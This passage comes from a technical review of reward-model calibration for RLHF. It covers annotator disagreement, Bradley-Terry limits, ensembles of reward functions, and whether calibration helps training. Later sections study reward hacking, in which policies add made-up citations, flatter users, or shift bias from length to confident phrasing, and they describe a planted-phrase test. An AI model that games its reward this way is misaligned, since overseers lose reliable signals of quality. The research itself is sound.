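Removing a prompt's average score leaves the gaps between its responses alone, so it doesn't change any predicted preference rate. Those rates raise a separate disagreement, because a 70% chance that response A beats response B can describe three different situations:

- The population is split: 70% of people always choose A, and the rest always choose B.
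- Individuals waver: each person would choose A on 70% of occasions.
- The model is unsure: everyone would choose the same response, and the model gives A a 70% chance of being that response.

### What a second vote reveals

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan given that prediction may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels are "yes" in both cases. A second, independent label for each scan distinguishes the cases, because doctors often disagree about ambiguous scans but never about clear ones.

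With preferences, people can also disagree with their own earlier choice. Take a large group of pairs for which a calibrated model predicts 70%, and assume that wavering people choose independently each time:

| Situation | Single votes for A | Two people agree | One person repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split population | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Wavering individuals | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Unsure model | 70% | 100% | 100% |

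The 58% is the chance that two independent votes both go to A (0.7², or 49%) or both go to B (0.3², or 9%). With one vote per pair, the result is the same in every row. Asking a second person shows whether the model is unsure, but only asking the same person again can distinguish a population that is split from individuals who waver.

Real data mix all three, and how much the true rates vary can be estimated from a second person's vote on each pair. If the true rate for a pair is p, two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose they disagree on 30% of the pairs predicted at 70%. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.15, so the average of p² is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 and the variance of p is 0.55 − 0.7² = 0.06. The standard deviation of the true rates is therefore about 24 percentage points. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that more labels per item reveal the distribution of true rates in more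 detail.

### Which decisions depend on the difference

If a chatbot only has to show A or B, A is the better choice in all three situations. Other decisions depend on the cause of the 70%. In a split population, learning each user's taste could raise the share of people who get the response they prefer from 70% to 100%. If individuals waver, there is no stable taste to learn. If the 70% reflects the model's uncertainty, the developer should collect more training data or send the question to an expert, though neither would resolve a difference in taste.

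### How often people disagree, with others and with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of chatbots that remember their users, asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

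If each choice were an independent draw, people who chose their favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. The 59% repeat rate for slight preferences corresponds to choosing the favourite about 71% of the time, so individual inconsistency alone could produce a 70% preference rate. However, the sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" would also have counted as a change.

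*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts and responses in two existing datasets, and counts a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Such differences were routine for the typical annotator. Some may be justified, because similar prompts are not identical.

Disagreement between people is also common. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In a sample of these pairs checked by hand, the researchers linked 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones to length, but only 14% and 24% to errors in the responses. Other causes included formatting, technical depth and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation.

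These causes suggest that many disagreements reflect differences in taste, which favours the split-population reading. But each annotator judged a pair only once, so some of the disagreement could still come from individual annotators wavering.

### Whether reward models detect disagreement

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This claim is too strong in principle, because a Bradley-Terry model that matched the vote shares would give two responses equal scores if people were evenly split between them and very different scores if everyone preferred the same one.

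*Diverging Preferences* found similar score gaps for agreed and disputed pairs, which supports the criticism. The researchers treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement and checked how often it correctly identified the disputed pair when a strongly disputed pair was compared with one on which annotators agreed. Models with a single score per response succeeded 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

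Models that predicted a distribution of scores did better. One predicted a mean and a variance for each response's score, and succeeded 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are modest improvements over guessing, but they show that the text contains some information about which comparisons will divide people.

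A mean and a variance describe a single cluster of opinion, but annotators may split into opposing camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings were often clustered or polarized in this way. Its reward model can predict distributions with several peaks, and did so more often for responses that divided people more.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose a developer knows every preference rate exactly. A single score per response may still be unable to reproduce them, as in the earlier cycle with three equally large groups of annotators:

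| Comparison | ABC group | BCA group | CAB group | True rate | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| B over C | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 50% |
| C over A | No | Yes | Yes | 67% | 50% |

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Raising A's score from there would improve the prediction against B but worsen the one against C by the same amount, so the slope of the loss is zero, which is enough to guarantee a minimum because the loss is convex. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which is off by 17 percentage points each time. Three reward functions, one for each group, would match every rate.

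*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, scores can match the majority's choice on every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. For three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. Under the paper's model of how annotators form rankings, which limits how much better one response can be than another, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. A cycle may be harmless, as in the paper's example of a fourth response that beats all three in the cycle.

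Scores can also give wrong probabilities when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 80% of people rank the responses ABC and 20% rank them CBA. The true preference rate is then 80% for A over B, B over C and A over C. But Bradley-Terry gaps add up, so matching the first two rates would force the prediction for A over C up to 94%. The best-fitting scores predict 73%, 73% and 87%. They rank the responses correctly, so best-of-n would work, but all three probabilities are wrong.

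### Matching the rates with several reward functions

For the sets of reward functions that Halpern and colleagues train, the predicted preference rate is the weighted share of functions rⱼ that score A higher than B:

p̂(x, A, B) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B)],

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1, and the term in brackets is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. They call the set ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and the true rate averages at most ε, over prompts and pairs of responses from a base policy.

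One function per annotator would always match the rates, but the set would be as large as the population. For m responses to one prompt, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough, or 46 for ten responses. However, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find them, even given every true rate. Such an algorithm could be used to check whether any population of consistent rankings fits a given table of rates, which is an NP-hard problem.

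An approximate match needs far fewer functions. If we draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k, the share who prefer A has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is therefore ε-pairwise calibrated. A typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) needs at most 25 functions, and one of 5 points needs at most 100, however large the population. This proves that a small set exists but doesn't show how to find it, because nobody observes an annotator's full reward function.

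The team therefore adds one model at a time and refits all the weights after each addition. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and the first model ranks A higher. The remaining error is −0.3, which pushes the next model towards B. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then give the correct 70% rate.

The team trained sets of up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Squared error of the best single function |
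|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | At least 0.137 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | At least 0.058 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | At least 0.068 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | At least 0.026 |

The votes come from people in three of the datasets and from reward models in PersonalLLM. The last column is the square of the average minority share, such as 0.37² for MultiPref. On all four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single function on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

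This standard is easy to meet, at least on MultiPref. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would predict 50% for every pair. Their squared error on MultiPref would be at most 0.065, less than half that of the best single function, even though their predictions would contain no information about the responses.

A set can also match the rates while including a function that almost nobody would endorse. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with only a limited loss of accuracy. The guarantee is weak for contentious data, because a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators at least twice as often as the best function does. On MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with an annotator's vote at least 37% of the time, so an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time.

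### Many populations, one set of rates

The functions in a calibrated set need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of a population ranks three responses ABC and half ranks them CBA, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Yet nobody in the first population likes B best, while a third of the second does. These populations cannot be distinguished using pairwise votes without annotators' identities, and Halpern and colleagues note that learning people's favourites among several responses would require rankings or best-of-several choices.

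The same ambiguity arises between prompts. Suppose 30% of people prefer the shorter answer to a coding question and 30% prefer the shorter answer to a history question. These could be the same people or entirely different ones. A developer who wants to offer a "concise" version of a chatbot needs to know which, so they have to record who cast each vote.

### When other people use the model

A reward model calibrated for one group of raters can be badly wrong for another. Suppose 90% of engineers prefer a technical answer to a plain one, but only 20% of novices do. If four fifths of the raters are engineers and the rest are novices, 76% of raters prefer the technical answer. If four fifths of the eventual users are novices and the rest are engineers, 34% of users do. Adjusting the temperature cannot correct this, because it never moves a prediction from one side of 50% to the other.

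The people who supply preferences are rarely a random sample of users. Arena voters, for example, choose to take part. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that the demographic mix of raters can change how a trained model behaves, and that majority voting can under-represent some groups. A majority vote among the raters in the example would record a preference for the technical answer and leave out the novices' view.

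*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence of how well reward models predict the preferences of new raters. Its participants compared responses that used their personal information with responses that did not. Existing Skywork reward models predicted their clear preferences 58.8% of the time on average, while a small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. The task was also new to the Skywork models, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of new raters.

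Recalibrating for new users requires some of their votes. A developer with a set of reward functions might need fewer, because they could keep the functions and refit only the weights. In the example, the weight on the "engineer" function would change from 0.8 to 0.2, and the weight on the "novice" function from 0.2 to 0.8. This works only if the functions capture how the groups differ, and functions can match the original rates without doing so.

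### The case for a single score

Developers who keep one score per response can reply that a deployed system must often choose one response. If 70% of people prefer A, always showing A gives 70% of people the response they prefer. Choosing a reward function at random in proportion to its weight, one of the uses that Halpern and colleagues propose, would show A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so only 58% of people would get the response they prefer.

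The results in *Diverging Preferences* support this reply. Modelling disagreement by predicting a variance as well as a mean made almost no difference to how often the model chose the response that annotators preferred. It did so 66.4% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The argument also holds when preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which models pairwise preferences directly and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat by a majority. For the three groups above, that policy shows A, B and C equally often. On any occasion, a third of people see their favourite, the same share as if the system always showed A.

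The reply is weaker when a system has other options, such as asking the user a question or showing two answers. Halpern and colleagues also suggest choosing the reward function that best fits a user's stated preferences, and accept that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested topics.

It also matters whether the same people are in the minority each time. If the 30% who prefer B vary from prompt to prompt, a system that follows the majority gives each user the response they prefer about 70% of the time. If they are always the same people, the system always gives 70% of users the response they prefer and never does so for the other 30%. The preference rates, and the single scores fitted to them, are identical in both cases.

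## Whether calibration improves training and resists reward hacking

A reward model can predict preference rates correctly without helping to train a better policy. Some researchers expect calibrated scores to improve training and to make it harder for a policy to hack the reward, that is, to raise its score without improving the quality the score stands for. Sceptics reply that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly.

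### The case that order is enough

Best-of-n sampling is the sceptics' clearest example, because it returns the same response after any strictly increasing change to a prompt's scores, such as adding an offset or dividing by a temperature. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the values of its scores.

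Sun and colleagues go further and would accept techniques that improve a reward model's accuracy without giving calibrated probabilities, provided the learned score is a strictly increasing function of the true score. They point out that people use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though these classifiers are overconfident, and that predicting a probability is potentially harder than predicting the winner.

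That condition is strict because h has to be the same for every prompt. A reward model with arbitrary prompt offsets fails it, even though it can be perfect for best-of-n. The paper's proof that matching the annotators' labels leads to the true order also requires the model to agree with more than 85% of labels. On data like OpenAI's, even the best possible model might match only about 84%. The argument for best-of-n doesn't depend on this proof, though.

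### What agreement guarantees about best-of-32

Researchers often validate a scorer by pooling its scores across many questions and correlating them with the true outcomes. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a decision could still lose given that correlation. With K candidates per question, a correlation r rules out the worst possible loss only if 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. For best-of-32, r must exceed 0.954.

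Viola checked 14 scorers, including one that used only length, on five benchmarks with verifiable answers, each with about 500 questions and 32 sampled answers per question. The highest of the 70 correlations was 0.473, far from a perfect correlation of 1. In 30 of the 70 cases, the scorer chose worse answers than a rule that always picked the same sample number, such as the seventh answer.

Those 30 results look worse than they are because Viola picked the best sample number in hindsight, and luck alone could put the best of 32 up to about five percentage points above random choice. Some of the 30 scorers may therefore have beaten random choice. The guarantees also describe the worst possible scorer with a given correlation, and a real reward model may not resemble it.

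Adding a constant to all the scores for one question (a prompt offset) changes the pooled correlation but not which answers best-of-n chooses. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same question predicted the actual losses better than the pooled correlation did, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.64. The sceptics are right about best-of-n, and a calibration step that improves overall agreement may not improve best-of-n's choices.

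### Why gaps matter when a policy learns

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can agree on every ranking and still produce different policies. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often and β is 1. The optimal policy then writes them at these rates:

| Scores | First response | Second response | Third response |
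|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

The difference matters if the second response is a confident falsehood. Changing β cannot turn one policy into the other, because the gaps have different proportions. But a temperature keeps the proportions, so the sceptics can fairly say that fitting one does only what tuning β could do here.

The gaps also affect how fast a policy learns. Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, adjusts a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the policy's average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance:

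reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − mean score)² over the policy's responses y to prompt x.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

An accurate reward model can still produce arbitrarily low variance. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality rises arbitrarily slowly, because the model gives all the likely responses almost equal scores. There is also an almost completely inaccurate model under which quality rises quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than everything else. This comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. Both proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

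### A perfectly accurate but slow teacher

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. The reward model ArmoRM stood in for human judgement. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. Another used ArmoRM's scores with the order intact but the responses less well separated. The team put all the scores on the same scale, so differences in variance reflect how well a model separates likely responses. Here are five of the seven sources of reward:

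| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, less separated | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

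The perfectly accurate model with low reward variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did, as judged by ArmoRM. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. Across the six models other than ArmoRM, improvement after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

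Six models are very few, and the team built one of them to be accurate but slow, which lowers the correlation with accuracy. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With a learned reward model, quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policy. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

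These results show that ranking responses correctly is not enough for policy training, but they don't show that calibration helps. A policy learns faster when the scores of its likely responses are far apart, but calibrated score gaps have to match how often people prefer one response to another. If people are almost evenly split between the likely responses, the calibrated gaps are small and the policy learns slowly, which may be appropriate.

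Win-rate scores avoid low variance because, without ties, their variance under the reference policy is 1/12 on every prompt, however close together the raw scores are. The drawback is that a prompt whose responses hardly differ in quality then influences the policy as strongly as any other.

### How training can undo calibration

A developer measures calibration on a particular set of responses, but training changes what the policy writes. Suppose 1,000 of the reference policy's responses get a score of 3. People judge 900 of them good, and the other 100 are weak answers that reached the same score because they contain a made-up citation. For this set, a score of 3 corresponds to exactly a 90% chance that a response is good.

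During training, the policy learns to add made-up citations everywhere because they raise the scores of weak answers. If 900 out of every 1,000 responses that score 3 are now weak answers with made-up citations, only 10% are good. The unchanged reward model still predicts that 90% are good, so its prediction at this score is off by 80 percentage points.

The formula for the optimal policy would not produce this shift, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays at nine to one. Real training adjusts tendencies that affect many responses, so a trick that raises the scores of weak answers can spread. Recalibrating afterwards would correct the prediction to 10%, but it would lower the score of the good responses just as much. To separate the two kinds of response, the reward model has to learn to recognise made-up citations.

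Even exact optimisation fails if the reward model overrates rare responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy writes a bad response 1% of the time and the reward model scores bad responses one point above good ones. A sample of 100 responses from the reference policy would contain about one bad response. But the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by exp(1/β), so it writes bad responses 60% of the time with β = 0.2 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

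### From scaling laws to prevention

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made this problem measurable with scaling laws for reward-model over-optimisation, which describe how true quality degrades as a developer optimises harder against a learned reward model. Researchers have since looked for ways to prevent this decline.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses people should label when a developer corrects a reward model before training. Labelling typical responses rarely covers the ones that training will exploit. They propose envelope sampling, which covers the responses that a policy might favour after training on any reward close to the current one. In practice, the developer trains a policy on the current reward model, samples responses from that policy and keeps the less likely ones at a higher rate.

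Suppose there are 1,000 different bad responses in the example above and β is 0.1. By their formulas, about 20,000 labels from envelope sampling are enough to correct all these errors with 95% confidence. With 186,000 labels on typical responses, the trained policy would still probably write bad responses at least 73% of the time. The calculation assumes that a label corrects only its own response. Real reward models generalise from labels, so the difference between the two methods should be smaller. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, correcting the judge with typical responses did not remove the reward hacking, while envelope sampling reduced it.

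A judge can also stay calibrated during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it.

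Only part of the improvement in the reward carried over to the policy, because in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from. The judge also estimated correctness rather than preference, and the team checked its estimates against an answer key that the judge never saw. A policy trained on preferences has more ways to score well without giving better answers. The test was also short, at 100 training steps.

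*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the uncertainty around each score and uses it to reweight the training signal in GRPO. It reports less reward hacking and better policies than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. Because the method changes both the uncertainty estimates and the way training uses the scores, the gains can't be credited to calibration alone.

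Other methods resist reward hacking without calibration. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) penalises large gradients, which steers the policy towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. The resulting policies had a higher win rate according to a GPT judge.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) instead trained reward models on adversarial examples. The most heavily trained version had a higher loss on held-out data than an ordinary reward model, yet a language model judge preferred the policies trained with it. Low held-out loss is therefore an unreliable sign that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

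### The planted-phrase test

Balashankar and colleagues tested directly whether their win-rate calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase to the start of every preferred response in the training data: "Sure" in the helpfulness data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. In the test data, they added the phrase to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that had learned to reward the phrase would score the wrong response higher. The calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test data than the uncalibrated ones.

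This result is hard to explain, because exact win-rate scores never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, so calibration alone could not correct a wrongly ordered pair. Estimating the scores from a limited number of samples may have produced ties. If a tie counts as half correct, turning wrong answers into ties raises the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong. Or the calibrated models may have differed in some other way, such as further training. The team doesn't explain the improvement.

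The test also involved no policy, so it measures reliance on a planted phrase but doesn't show whether a policy would exploit that phrase. The paper's training experiments are more relevant. At the same KL divergence on the helpfulness data, policies trained on win-rate scores also earned higher average raw scores from the larger reward model that served as judge. That judge may share some errors with the reward model used in training.

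### Removing one bias and strengthening another

Lamparth and colleagues did train policies, and found that correcting a reward model for length can cause a different problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment tested length-penalty weights of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. With no penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

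A reward model may favour both length and confident phrasing. In reward bias substitution, when one of these features stops raising the score, training puts more pressure on the other. Standard checks miss this because a typical correction estimates the effect of length on a fixed dataset and subtracts it, so the corrected scores on that dataset no longer depend on length, by construction. But the trained policy writes different responses, on which the same correction may be too small, too large or offset by another bias.

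Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed dataset, including ranking accuracy and win rate, can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even when the true reward is known. Measuring several features of the optimised policy's responses at once can distinguish these outcomes, but they reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to do this. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

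This experiment used penalties fixed in advance, so a correction fitted to data might redirect less pressure. But the accuracy gains from the local regression on length and from *CHARM* were measured largely on fixed benchmarks, which cannot rule out a substitution.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer who combines several reward models also needs their scores to be on a common scale, even if each model orders responses correctly. Suppose one model's scores typically vary by 10 points, and it gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 0. Another's scores typically vary by 1 point, and it gives them 0 and 2. The raw averages are 2.5 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Dividing each score by its model's typical variation reduces A's lead on the first model to 0.5 and leaves B's lead on the second at 2. The averages are then 0.25 for A and 1 for B, so B wins.

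Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore standardise each model's scores before averaging them, using separate data to estimate the mean and spread. If equal steps in a model's score don't correspond to equal steps in quality, they recommend fitting each model to a shared target, for example with isotonic regression. Calibration matters here because even an order-preserving change to one model's scores can change which response the group selects.

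A common scale does not remove errors that the models share. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four models reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would have.

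Detecting an error that all the reward models share requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an answer key. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. These errors do more harm when more answers are sampled. Under certain assumptions about the errors, the upper bound on how much the chosen answer's score overstates its quality on average grows with the square root of log n, where n is the number of answers sampled, so it doubles between best-of-4 and best-of-256.

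Afrin and Shihab tested combinations of five models for choosing among up to 32 solutions per problem, which a small language model had written for school maths problems. Compared with using one model at a time, averaging all five reduced the overstatement of the chosen solution's score by 0.107, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average of five chose a correct solution for 10% of the 120 test problems, while perfect selection would have reached about 37%. More elaborate weightings did not clearly beat the plain average.

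### The comparison that would settle the matter

A direct test would train separate policies on one reward model's raw scores, its scores with a fitted temperature, or its win-rate scores. People would then compare the policies' responses without knowing which policy produced them. Human judges matter because many of the training experiments above used a reward model or a language model as the final judge, and such a judge may share the biases that the policy learned to exploit.

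The developer would have to tune β separately for each version. Otherwise, the temperature could appear to help only because it changed the effective strength of the KL penalty. About 780 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50%. Each version would also need several training runs, since runs differ by chance.

A test of resistance to reward hacking should continue training well past the point where human ratings peak, and people would judge responses from several stages of each run. If calibration helps, human ratings should fall later, or fall less at the same KL divergence, for policies trained on calibrated scores than for those trained on uncalibrated scores. The same judgements would show whether the reward model's ECE, measured before policy training, still holds for the policy's later responses.

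The experiment should also include a version of the scores that keeps the order of responses within every prompt but deliberately distorts the gaps between them. If training on those scores produced an equally good policy, the sceptics would be right about reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n.
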